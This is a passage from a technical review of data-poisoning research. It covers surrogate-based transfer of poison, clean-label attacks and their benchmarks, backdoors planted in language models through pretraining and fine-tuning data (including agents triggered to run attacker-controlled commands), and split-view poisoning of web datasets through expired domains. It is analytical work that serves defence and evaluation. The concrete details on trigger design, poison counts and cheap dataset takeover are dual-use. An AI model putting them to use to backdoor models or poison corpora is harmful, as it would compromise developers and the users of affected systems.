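| (−3, 4) | 0 | (−0.06, 0.08) | 0 |

The size of the surrogate's gradient has no effect because the attacker uses only its direction, but doubling the target's gradient would double every number in the last column. With two features, unrelated gradients often align fairly well by chance. With the 784 pixels of a digit image, the cosine of two random directions is typically within about 0.04 of zero, so an attack computed on an unrelated surrogate would have almost no effect on the target.

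The variability of the loss, V, is the variance of the surrogate's loss at the attack point when the attacker retrains the surrogate on other data from the same source. If V is high, a peak the attacker finds in the loss may be due to chance in the surrogate's training data, and the target may have no peak there.

The size and variability measures are meaningful only for comparing models from the same learning algorithm, while alignment can also compare a support vector machine with a neural network. A designer can calculate all three without simulating an attack. An attacker who doesn't have the target model can calculate only the variability, because the other two require the target's gradient.

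### Poisoning digits and faces

For the main poisoning experiment, Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s. Each target classifier learned from 500 images. The attacker used another 1,000 to optimize the poison, and the researchers measured the error on a further 1,000. They raised the poison rate from 0 to 20%, or 125 added images, and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

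The eight surrogates were strongly and weakly regularized versions of four classifiers: a linear support vector machine, a support vector machine that compares images by similarity, logistic regression and a ridge classifier. The targets were models of the same eight kinds, plus two random forests (which take a vote among 100 decision trees), two small neural networks and a convolutional network. Neural networks served only as targets because there was no efficient way to optimize this kind of poison against them.

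Perfect-knowledge attacks damaged the complex version of each classifier more than the simple version, as expected from the gradient sizes. In the transfer tests, the best surrogates generally matched the target in complexity. The exceptions were the simple versions of logistic regression and ridge, which seemed to transfer better to linear targets in general. Alignment correlated with how much damage a surrogate attack did relative to the perfect-knowledge attack.

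In a separate evasion test on the same two digits, with 5,900 training images for the target and 5,900 others for the surrogates, simple surrogates instead worked better on average whatever the target was. They worked almost as well when the attacker had only a fifth of the surrogate data. Demontis and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the loss varies. In evasion, complex surrogates have irregular losses that change from one training set to the next, so attacks made on a smooth surrogate transfer better. The poisoning loss is already fairly stable for most classifiers, so alignment matters more, and two models tend to align when their regularization is similar.

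A poisoner therefore benefits from knowing how strongly the target is regularized, which falls under the learning algorithm (k.iii) in the 2014 list, but an evader can do without this knowledge by choosing a simple surrogate.

Random forests resisted the transferred poison well, and so did neural networks when the poison came from simple linear surrogates. The researchers suggest that such flexible models can fit a few odd samples without changing how they classify the rest. That flexibility did not protect random forests against evasion on digits. One tree tested whether a pixel's brightness was above 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack defeated the test by raising the brightness from 0 to 0.028. A model's resistance to transferred poison is therefore weak evidence of its resistance to transferred evasion.

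The second poisoning experiment used photographs of six famous people. The classifier had to distinguish the person with the most photographs (530) from the other five (758 together). The training, validation and test sets had 300 images each, and the experiment was again repeated ten times. Demontis and colleagues report that the faces confirmed their main findings, but the statistical support is weaker. For each learning algorithm, they tested whether the simple and complex surrogates differed in how well their poison transferred on average. The difference was significant for all four algorithms on digits but for none on faces, where p-values ranged from 0.11 to 0.75. They attribute the lack of significance to the small training sets. Ten repetitions also make the test insensitive, since poison from one surrogate has to transfer better in at least nine of them for the difference to be significant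 at the usual 5% level.

This test does not directly address the claim about matched complexity, because simple and complex surrogates could do equally well on average even if each worked better against targets of its own kind. The evidence for the claim comes from the pattern of results across pairs of models and from the alignment measurements.

The poisoning results cover small binary classifiers and poison meant to raise the overall error. They do not show how poison transfers when an attacker wants a large network to make one particular mistake.

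### When the surrogate attack does more damage

Some surrogate attacks on digits raised the target's error more than the perfect-knowledge attack on the same target. This is consistent with the inequality, under which a surrogate attack can at best match the perfect-knowledge attack, because the inequality compares the best possible attacks under a linear approximation of the loss. In the experiment, both attackers used a gradient search on the curved loss itself, and such a search can stop at a local maximum below the global one.

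Demontis and colleagues think that a smoother surrogate sometimes leads the search past low local maxima to a point where the target's loss is higher. The poisoned images are consistent with this. Those made for complex classifiers had hardly changed from their starting images, which suggests that the search stopped early, while those made for simple classifiers had changed visibly.

In the paper's own results, less informed attackers sometimes did more damage than attackers with perfect knowledge. This undercuts its description of perfect-knowledge attacks as providing "empirical upper bounds" on the loss of performance, and is another case of what Gilmer and colleagues call hardness inversion. An attacker with perfect knowledge could also train the surrogate and run the better attack, so a designer should at least report the highest damage from any attack tried.

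This also makes the gap between the two curves harder to interpret as a measure of the value of secrecy. If the surrogate attack does more damage, the gap is negative. Hiding the parameters cannot have helped the attacker, so a negative gap reflects a weak search by the perfect-knowledge attack. A small positive gap is ambiguous for the same reason. Secrecy may protect the model very little, or the perfect-knowledge attack may have done much less damage than was possible.

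### Surrounding a target image

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, studied poison meant to make a network misclassify one chosen image. The attack is "clean-label" because the attacker alters ordinary images so slightly that people still label them correctly. The attacker cannot access the victim's outputs or parameters, but can collect similar training data and train surrogate models.

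The victims used transfer learning. In this method, a developer uses a network already trained on a large collection to turn each new image into a list of features, then trains only a final linear classifier on those features. This takes far less data than training a whole network. Transfer learning is unrelated to the transfer of attacks.

An earlier method, feature collision, alters a poisoned image until its features nearly match those of the target image. A victim model trained to label the poisoned image a ship will probably label the target a ship too. This worked when the attacker had the victim's network, but another network computes different features, and the two images may not be close together in those features.

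Zhu and colleagues instead surround the target with several poisoned images. With φ for the features, x_t for the target and x₁ to x_k for the poisoned images, the condition is

φ(x_t) = Σ cⱼφ(xⱼ), where every cⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ cⱼ = 1

This makes the target's features a weighted average of the poisoned images' features. A linear classifier's score for an average is the average of its scores, so if it scores two poisoned images 2 and 4 for "ship", it scores the point halfway between them 3. Zhu and colleagues proved that the target's features are such an average if and only if every linear classifier that assigns all the poisoned images to one class also assigns the target to that class. They called the method the convex polytope attack, after the shape that the poisoned images form around the target. An unknown network may still place the target outside this shape, but getting the target inside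 a region is easier than matching a single point.

The researchers tested the polytope attack on CIFAR-10. The victims' feature networks had trained on 48,000 clean images, and their final classifiers then trained on 500 images, five of them poisoned. The attacker wanted the victim to classify a particular image of a frog as a ship, and the researchers repeated the attack with 50 frog images. They made the poison using 18 surrogate models with six network designs, then tested it on victims with those designs and two others. Feature collision never succeeded more than half the time, while the polytope attack succeeded about half the time or more against most victims. It could still work when the surrogates and the victim's feature network had no training images in common.

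Some of these conditions favoured the attacker. The victims deliberately trained their models until they fitted the 500 images almost perfectly, and kept the feature network fixed. When the victim retrained the whole network, the attack almost never succeeded. It failed completely against one design among the surrogates and succeeded most often against a design that was not among them, so knowing the victim's design did not help here.

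Zhu and colleagues then applied the same condition to several layers of the surrogates at once. This raised the success rate above 60% against victim models that shared a design with one of the surrogates, but the attack still rarely worked on GoogLeNet, whose design differed more from the surrogates'. They call a victim model "gray-box" if the attacker knows its design and "black-box" otherwise, although the attacker lacks the trained parameters in both cases.

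### A common benchmark

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, compared several such attacks under the same conditions. They first recreated the original experiments, in which feature collision succeeded 92% of the time and the polytope attack 88%. When they tested the same poison on a network design the attacker had not used, the rates fell to 4% and 16%.

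Their benchmark lets the attacker alter 25 of the 2,500 images on which the victim trains its final classifier, with smaller changes per pixel than Zhu and colleagues had allowed. The attacker has one network. The researchers test the poison on that network and on two other designs, with 100 trials per test. A harder version uses TinyImageNet, a collection with more classes. The table gives the success rates:

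| Attack | CIFAR-10, attacker's own network | CIFAR-10, other designs | TinyImageNet, attacker's own network | TinyImageNet, other designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 49% | 2% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 14% | 1% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 3% | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 3% | 0.5% |

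An appendix gives lower CIFAR-10 rates for every attack except bullseye polytope, including 16% and 3.5% for feature collision. This does not affect the largest gap on CIFAR-10, which is between bullseye polytope's 85% and 8.5%. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) had reported that its attack transferred better than the convex polytope attack, with success rates about 50% higher on some victims. In the benchmark, its advantage was large on the attacker's own network but very small on the others.

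Part of the gap arose because the attacker prepared the poison on only one network. Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested attackers who used several designs at once, as Zhu and colleagues had done. With 250 poisoned images, feature collision based on one network succeeded 93% of the time on that network and 17% on the others. Using several designs lowered the first rate to 79% but raised the second to 69%. With 50 poisoned images, success on the other networks rose less, from 7% to 19.5%.

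Poison also worked less well on other network designs when victims trained a new network from scratch. In Witches' Brew, the most successful attack in that test, the attacker searches for poison whose training gradient resembles the gradient that would teach the model the wrong answer. The attacker used a ResNet-18 network and poisoned 1% of the data. The attack succeeded on 45% of new ResNet-18 networks, 25% of MobileNetV2 networks and 8% of VGG11 networks.

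Other differences between the attacker's setup and the victim's training mattered as much as the network's design. When the victim used a standard optimizer and randomly flipped and cropped its training images, which is common practice, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 51% and that of the clean-label backdoor fell from 86% to 1%. The attacker also had to know the exact target. When the researchers flipped the target image horizontally after the poisoning, feature collision succeeded 7% of the time and the convex polytope attack 40%. This supports Cinà and colleagues' decision to list knowledge of the target input separately.

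The benchmark also showed that two studies reporting the same poison rate may have tested attacks under very different conditions, which makes their results hard to compare. At a constant rate of 1%, the polytope attack succeeded every time with five poisoned images among 500, but only 26% of the time with 500 among 50,000. Feature collision's success rate rose from 46% to 78% between the same two settings.

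### Easy and hard targets

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, object that average success rates hide large differences between targets. They applied the Witches' Brew method to 100 images of planes, using each of the nine other classes in turn as the attacker's target class. They ran every attack eight times, at a poison rate of 1%. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks succeeded every time and 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

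To predict which images would be hard to attack, they trained clean models from 100 random starting points and recorded how often each image was classified correctly during training. Images that the models classified correctly through nearly all of training were harder to attack. For planes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 images classified correctly most often and 93.83% of the time on the 50 classified correctly least often.

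Some of that difference may not be due to the poison, because the clean model already gave the answer the attacker wanted for 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and wrong answer in the full experiment. Xu and colleagues removed these from a later analysis but apparently not from this comparison. On TinyImageNet, the measure did not consistently predict which images were hard, and they attribute this to too few training images per class.

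The difference between easy and hard targets grew as the poison rate fell. For dogs, the attack succeeded on 96% of hard targets and 99% of easy ones at a rate of 1%, but on 26% of hard targets and 66% of easy ones at 0.1%. A designer who tested only the higher rate would have missed the 40-point difference at the lower one.

Xu and colleagues recommend a "worst-case evaluation", which tests attacks on the targets that are hardest for the attacker. For a designer who has to protect every image, the worst case is the easiest target, and the older averages were too low for such targets. The results do help a designer decide which images need extra protection.

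They did not measure transfer. They assume an attacker who knows the clean training data, the network's design and the training method, because attacks through surrogates "suffer a severe performance drop". They cite the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues for this claim. It is true of attackers with one surrogate, but the same benchmark showed a much smaller drop for feature collision with several surrogates and a large amount of poison. It is also not known whether an image that is hard to attack with full knowledge is equally hard to attack through a surrogate.

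### Language models of different sizes

*Winter Soldier* tested transfer between language models. It uses poisoning to protect a dataset. The owner plants a secret in the data to find out later whether someone has trained a model on it. The secret is a meaningless prompt paired with a random response, and it never appears in the training data. Instead, the owner searches for texts whose training gradients resemble the secret's, as measured by a cosine. This cosine compares two texts on one model, whereas the alignment measure of Demontis and colleagues, also a cosine, compares two models.

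The experiment tested every combination of surrogate and target among models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers trained each target from a new random initialization on data that included the poison. They then entered the secret prompt and checked whether the secret response was among the target's ten most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words).

On the smallest target, poison from a surrogate of the same size gave a result that an unpoisoned model would have about an 8 × 10⁻⁴ probability of matching by chance. That probability fell to about 2 × 10⁻⁷ with poison from the middle-sized surrogate and 3 × 10⁻¹¹ with the largest. The paper concludes that poison transfers between model sizes and that larger surrogates produce more effective poison.

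These probabilities make the differences look larger than they are. The test used four secrets, each with a one-token response from a vocabulary of 49,136. A random token has about a 0.0002 chance of being among the top ten, so the three probabilities correspond to one, two and three successes out of four. Even one success is unlikely to be chance, so the poison did transfer, but the advantage of larger surrogates on this target is only one or two additional secrets.

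The models also shared a training recipe and a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and they learned from the same kinds of text. *Winter Soldier* does not test transfer to a model with a different tokenizer. An ordinary quality filter flagged all of its poisoned texts. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) used a different method and found that fine-tuning data written by one language model could shift the opinions of models from other families.

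## Backdoors in language models that need no access to the model

An attacker who poisons training data to make a model err on an unaltered input has to work out how the poisoned data will affect an input that data does not contain. This requires gradients, which the attacker must compute on a surrogate if the real model is unavailable. An attacker who plants a backdoor can skip this calculation, because the poisoned data can pair the trigger with the wanted behavior.

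### Why a trigger needs no gradient

In the two-level problem, the attacker chooses the poison D_p by its effect on a validation set D_val. For a backdoor, D_val is a set of inputs that contain the trigger, each paired with the behavior the attacker wants. The attacker can use more pairs of the same kind as D_p and leave the optimization to the victim, whose training lowers the loss on every example it gets, including these. A model that has learned these pairs will usually respond to new triggered inputs the same way.

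The trigger should be rare, because training on clean examples that contain it would undo the backdoor. Suppose the spam filter described earlier, with weights of 1 for "buy" and 5 for "viagra" and a threshold of 5, also has a feature for a meaningless word, with a weight of 0. Without knowing any of these weights, the attacker adds an email to the training data that contains all three words and is labelled legitimate. It scores 6, so training lowers the three weights together. After two steps of 0.2 they are 0.6, 4.6 and −0.4. The email now scores 4.8 and passes, while "Buy Viagra!" without the extra word scores 5.2 and is still caught. If the weights for "buy" and "viagra" fall much further, training on ordinary spam raises them again. The meaningless word appears in no clean email, so its weight stays negative.

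An attacker who writes a document used in pretraining also writes its labels, because a language model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it, and the label at each point is the next token in the document. Labels are harder to control in spam filtering. Biggio and colleagues conceded in 2012 that a spammer cannot make the recipient mark a message as legitimate.

### The image backdoors of 2017

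In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) studied an attacker with almost complete control, either a company that trains a network for a customer or someone who offers a trained network for download. This attacker may change the training data, the training settings and the finished weights. The customer chooses the network's design and tests the result on images the attacker does not have. Despite having so much control, the attacker's main method was to add copies of training images, each with a trigger and a wrong label.

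On handwritten digits, the trigger was a small mark in one corner. An attack meant to make the network read every marked digit as the next digit up succeeded more than 99% of the time, without raising the network's average error on clean digits. The attack still worked when poisoned images made up only 10% of the training data. In a second test, a network that recognized American traffic signs misclassified more than 90% of stop signs with a small sticker as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

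The experiments used the attacker's other powers only occasionally. Some runs on digits required changes to the training settings. In another experiment, a user retrained the last layers of the traffic-sign network on Swedish signs, after which the trigger lowered accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%. The attacker could lower it further, to 45.1%, by multiplying the weights of the neurons that detected the trigger by 20, but accuracy on clean signs then fell to 68.3%. That step required access to the trained parameters, but the original backdoor came from the training data.

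Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, studied an attacker who does not know the network's design, training data or parameters. This attacker can only add a few labelled images to the training data, for example as an insider on the team that collects them. They attacked a face recognition system trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. Five poisoned images were enough to make the system mistake slightly varied copies of one photograph for a person of the attacker's choice. With 57 poisoned images, it made the same mistake for more than 90% of faces that wore a certain pair of glasses.

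Five images are 0.0008% of the dataset and 57 are just under 0.01%, while much of the earlier work had assumed poisoning rates around 20%. These percentages slightly understate the scale of the poisoning, because the dataset has about 470 images per person, so 57 poisoned images would be about a tenth of those labelled with an average target's name. Still, the attacker trained no surrogate model and calculated no gradients.

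### Poison in pretraining text

A chatbot's developer first pretrains a model on text from the web, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This post-training usually includes supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, often followed by a method such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better of two answers. An attacker who can only publish text on the web can influence the pretraining data, but the backdoor must then survive post-training.

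Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test this by pretraining poisoned models from scratch. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and let the attacker write 0.1% of the text, or 100 million tokens. The attacker does not know the model's design or tokenizer, cannot choose where in the training the poison appears, and has no influence on post-training. The attacker does not even know how the finished chatbot will mark the turns of a conversation, so the poisoned documents imitated the formats of five other chatbots. After clean fine-tuning and DPO, the results for four separate attacks were as follows:

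| What the attacker wants | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish instead of an answer | Yes | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repetition of the prompt, which may contain secrets | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Answers to harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
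| Preference for a chosen product or a false fact | No | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

The failure on harmful requests is hard to interpret. The trigger did change the models' output, often into incoherent text, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that their briefly trained models may have been too weak to learn the intended pattern. The failure could also mean that safety training removes this kind of backdoor more easily, since it teaches the model to do the opposite of what the backdoor does.

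The gibberish attack was the strongest, so the researchers repeated it at lower poison rates. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and 0.001% still had a clear effect after post-training, while 0.0001% did not. Every model was trained on the same amount of text, so 0.001% was always one million tokens. The experiment therefore could not show whether the attacker needs a fixed share of the corpus or a fixed number of poisoned tokens.

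### A near-constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the two. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice as much text, so the corpora ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. For each of these eight combinations of model and corpus size, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and trained every version three times, for a total of 72 models.

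The backdoor again made the models produce gibberish after a trigger. To measure this, Souly and colleagues had the models continue 300 pieces of ordinary text with and without the trigger and compared the continuations' perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. They considered the text visibly damaged if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

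The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. Their share of each standard corpus is 420,000 divided by its size:

| Parameters | Tokens in the corpus | Share that is poison | Documents needed to match the smallest model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 833 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,917 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,417 |

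The poisoning rate did not appear to determine success. If it had, 250 documents would have affected the largest model much less than the smallest. According to Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, the smallest model's perplexity rose latest and least with 250 documents, by about 240, while that of the others rose by more than 400. With 500 documents, the four models' curves largely overlapped. The backdoors appeared after the models had processed similar numbers of poisoned documents, whatever the size of the corpus.

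A second set of experiments used a different behavior, switching from English to German after the trigger. The researchers took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its training at poison rates between 0.1% and 5%. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. The attack needed more of them when each poisoned batch, the group of examples a model processes in one training step, contained more poison. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, and that putting more of the poisoned examples in each batch leaves fewer such steps.

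Fine-tuning gave the same picture. One attacker wanted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chatbot, to answer harmful requests when they contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned ones were necessary. In another test, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo learned to answer in German after a trigger. At dataset sizes of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, the success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5–9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest. The researchers summarized the GPT-3.5-turbo results in a fitted formula:

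success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives a number of poisoned examples only about 17% higher at 100,000 examples than at 1,000. Its rounded constants give 37 and 32, fewer than the experiments needed, so it is a better guide to the growth than to the actual numbers. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, mattered more than the amount of clean data. In tests on 1,000 examples, the required number of poisoned examples rose from 20 at the highest learning rate to 90 at the lowest.

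This changes how attacker models should state the attacker's capability. Earlier studies mostly specified a poison rate, so the number of poisoned documents grew in proportion to the corpus. Poisoning a corpus of ten trillion tokens would take about 208,000 documents at the smallest model's rate, but only 250 if the required count stays constant. The experiments end at 260 billion tokens, so the second figure is an extrapolation. The models' security evaluation curves nearly coincide when plotted against poison count, but plotting them against poison rate makes each model appear to have its own threshold and the largest model look the most fragile.

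Anthropic argues that this result is of limited value to attackers, because their main difficulty has always been getting their text into a corpus at all, and an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. It also describes the tested behaviors as low-stakes and says the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviors such as writing insecure code.

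The backdoors were also tested against little post-training. In the German experiments, Souly and colleagues imitated safety training by teaching the poisoned models to answer in English even when a question was in German. This brought the success rate close to zero for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and 100 such examples brought it below 30% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The training directly opposed the planted behavior, as safety training would oppose a backdoor for harmful requests. The results are weaker evidence about backdoors whose behavior post-training does not address.

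### Agents that run the attacker's commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behavior in agents that carry out a user's requests by writing computer commands. The backdoor made the agent include a command that gave the attacker control of the user's machine. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with a poison rate of 0.1%, then gave each model clean fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. As in the 2024 study, the attacker knows neither the model's design nor its training recipe.

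They compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string, which the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was an ordinary string that could already occur on the intended victim's computer. The table gives average success rates over three training runs, with the more effective of two poison designs:

| Trigger and measure | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
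| Ordinary string, at least one success in 32 attempts | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Ordinary string, single attempt | 0.7% | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, at least one success in 32 attempts | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Rare string, single attempt | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The headline figure of about 92% therefore applies to one kind of trigger and counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. Hu and colleagues argue that this is the right measure because a deployed agent receives the trigger many times. A single attempt produced the command about half the time. Results also varied widely between runs, from 24% to 84% on the 32-attempt measure for the middle model and the ordinary trigger. On requests without a trigger, the poisoned agents almost never produced the command and performed about as well as clean ones.

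NIST describes backdoors as requiring control of both training and test data, which is a common assumption. The ordinary trigger weakens this assumption because it comes from the victim's own request. The attacker has to predict some text that will occur on the victim's computer but needs no access to that computer.

The attack weakened at lower rates and nearly disappeared at 0.01% and below. For the largest model and the rare trigger, one training run at 0.1% gave a 32-attempt success rate of 20%. The success rate was 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. With 250 documents, which had been enough for gibberish, the agents never produced the command at any of the three model sizes.

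### How the rates fit with a constant count

These failures do not refute the 2025 finding that the number of poisoned documents needed for a given behavior does not grow with the corpus. That number can differ between behaviors, so 250 documents may not be enough for every one. Souly and colleagues measured gibberish during pretraining, where almost any disruption counts as success, whereas Hu and colleagues required one specific command, in a new format, after three further stages of training.

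A document is also a poor unit for comparing the studies. The poisoned documents of 2025 averaged 1,680 tokens, and those in the agent study about 200. The 2,500 short documents that had a faint effect on the largest agent therefore contain about as many tokens as the 250 long ones that reliably produced gibberish. The two studies of gibberish agree better when both are measured in tokens. Souly and colleagues place the threshold between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000 (250 documents), and Zhang and colleagues tested rates that imply a threshold between 100,000 and one million.

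Whether the agent backdoor also follows a constant count is still open. In the main experiment every model learned from 100 billion tokens, so a rate of 0.1% was always about 500,000 documents, and the results fit either rule. Hu and colleagues did run a few tests in which larger models had larger corpora. With the rare trigger and 50,000 documents in each, they got these results:

| Parameters | Tokens in the corpus | Poison rate | Success in at least one of 32 attempts |
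|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

These results fit neither rule. A constant count would give similar results in every row, and a constant rate would give the best result in the first. The middle model even did better here than in the main experiment, where it received ten times as many poisoned documents and averaged 4.0%. Each row is a single training run, and runs differed so much elsewhere that chance could easily account for the pattern.

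### Clean data that strengthens poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can make the poison work, whereas both rules assume that clean data either dilute it or have no effect on it. In their main experiment, a language model instructed to answer only in German wrote lists of numbers, containing no German, for users with a certain name. A copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without that instruction. A copy fine-tuned on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the name, and never otherwise. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps as the mixture took did not have this effect.

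An attacker without access to the model cannot use this version, because a trait passes through unrelated numbers only between models that start from the same parameters. But the effect also appeared where that condition did not apply. A small network trained on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a patch and the wrong label "7", misread 9.8% of patched digits from other classes as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 raised this rate to 60.5%, whereas adding 9,000 clean images of other digits lowered it slightly.

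Clarke and colleagues explain the effect as a problem of attribution. In the poisoned examples, the trigger always appears together with a certain kind of task, so the model cannot tell which of them calls for the behavior, and it tends to credit the task. Clean examples of the same task, without the trigger or the behavior, rule this out. The ordinary spam in the earlier filter does similar work when it pushes the weights of "buy" and "viagra" back up and leaves the extra word to explain the label. Their regression model gives the strength of the backdoor as

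L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, between 0 and 1, is how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists crediting the task and the trigger, and c is much the larger. With the values they chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, a set of 5,000 poisoned examples gives L = 0.03 alone and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean ones.

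As such clean data increases, L approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their rate. With 500 poisoned examples instead of 5,000, the limit is 0.25, so adding clean data cannot make up for having too few poisoned examples. This may explain why the required number is nearly constant. The fine-tuning data of Souly and colleagues did contain the right contrast, since for every harmful request that had the trigger and was answered, there was one that lacked the trigger and was refused. It is uncertain whether the explanation extends to pretraining. Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, and found that clean data began to weaken the backdoor once batches averaged less than one poisoned example. The 13-billion-parameter model of 2025 was trained on one poisoned document per billion tokens, far more text than a batch holds, and still learned its backdoor.

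The finding also affects how to test for poisoning. When Clarke and colleagues kept the dataset at 30,000 examples and varied the poison rate, German answers rose from zero to 58.7% at a 30% rate, then fell back to zero when all the data were poisoned. Designers who plot a security evaluation curve normally assume that a higher poison rate means a stronger attack. Here, a designer who tested only the highest rate would have missed the attack, as would an auditor who trained a model on the suspicious examples alone.

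### The knowledge items of 2014, filled in

The attacker in the two studies that start from pretraining and end with a finished chatbot or agent has the following entries on the list that Biggio and colleagues drew up:

| Item | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| k.i: training data | Only the attacker's own documents |
| k.ii: features | That the model reads text, but not how its tokenizer divides it |
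| k.iii: learning algorithm | That the model learns to predict text, but not its design, settings or post-training |
| k.iv: trained parameters | Nothing |
| k.v: feedback | None |

The last two items are empty, and k.iv must be, because the parameters do not exist when the attacker writes the documents. Under k.ii and k.iii, the attacker has only common knowledge about language models. Souly and colleagues state only what their attacker can change. According to Anthropic, they built the gibberish from the model's vocabulary, which would require slightly more knowledge under k.ii, but Zhang and colleagues produced the same behavior without that knowledge.

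The attacker does know exactly which inputs the model should get wrong, because the attacker invents the trigger. Cinà and colleagues added this item to the list.

This table can be read as evidence that the 2014 scheme still works. The scheme has a place for every assumption and for the poison count, which falls under the number of samples the attacker controls (c.iii). The empty rows show that hiding the weights, the design or the training recipe does not prevent this attack, so the defender has to limit what outsiders can add to the data. The attacker profile is not new, since the attacker of the 2014 intrusion detector also lacked the training data, the trained parameters and feedback.

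The other reading is that the knowledge scale no longer separates strong attackers from weak ones. The attacker in *BadNets*, who knows nearly everything, and the one imagined by Chen and colleagues, who knows nearly nothing, both reach success rates above 90%. Attackers with the same entries in the table get results ranging from gibberish on every triggered prompt to no measurable effect on harmful requests. In the agent study, two attackers who differed only in how they worded the poison succeeded on 92.7% and 3.2% of prompts. None of these differences appear in the knowledge items. The choice of behavior is part of the attacker's goal, and the number of documents is part of the attacker's capability. The presence of suitable clean data is part of neither, since the victim supplies it.

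The second reading has good support for simple behaviors. If an uninformed attacker can make the model produce gibberish every time, more knowledge cannot raise the success rate and could at most reduce the number of poisoned documents needed. The reading has much less support where the uninformed attacker failed, as with harmful requests or an agent poisoned with 250 documents. None of these studies gave the same task to a better-informed attacker, who might have succeeded.

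## Getting poisoned text into a training corpus: what the attacker must know and control

In the pretraining experiments, the researchers put the poisoned documents into the corpus themselves. A real attacker can only publish text and hope that it gets through the data pipeline. A crawler has to fetch the page, a program has to extract the text, and filters have to keep it. Even an attacker who knows nothing about the model has to know or control something about this pipeline, and how much depends on the dataset.

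### Datasets with a public list or timetable

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identified two weaknesses that let an attacker be sure of poisoning a dataset without guessing which pages its makers would collect.

Large image datasets such as LAION-400M, which has about 408 million entries, contain captions and web addresses but not the images themselves. Users download the images from those addresses, sometimes years after the makers compiled the list. By then some domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one controls which images its addresses return. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's makers and its users see different content. The attacker has to know the list, which is public, but not when anyone will download the images, because the attacker keeps control of a domain after buying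 it.

In the ten datasets the researchers examined, between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images were on expired domains. An attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, for $60 a year. To test whether this was enough, the researchers trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images for each of ten targets. They left the captions unchanged, as a real attacker would have to. The model gave six of the ten target images the wrong label the researchers had chosen.

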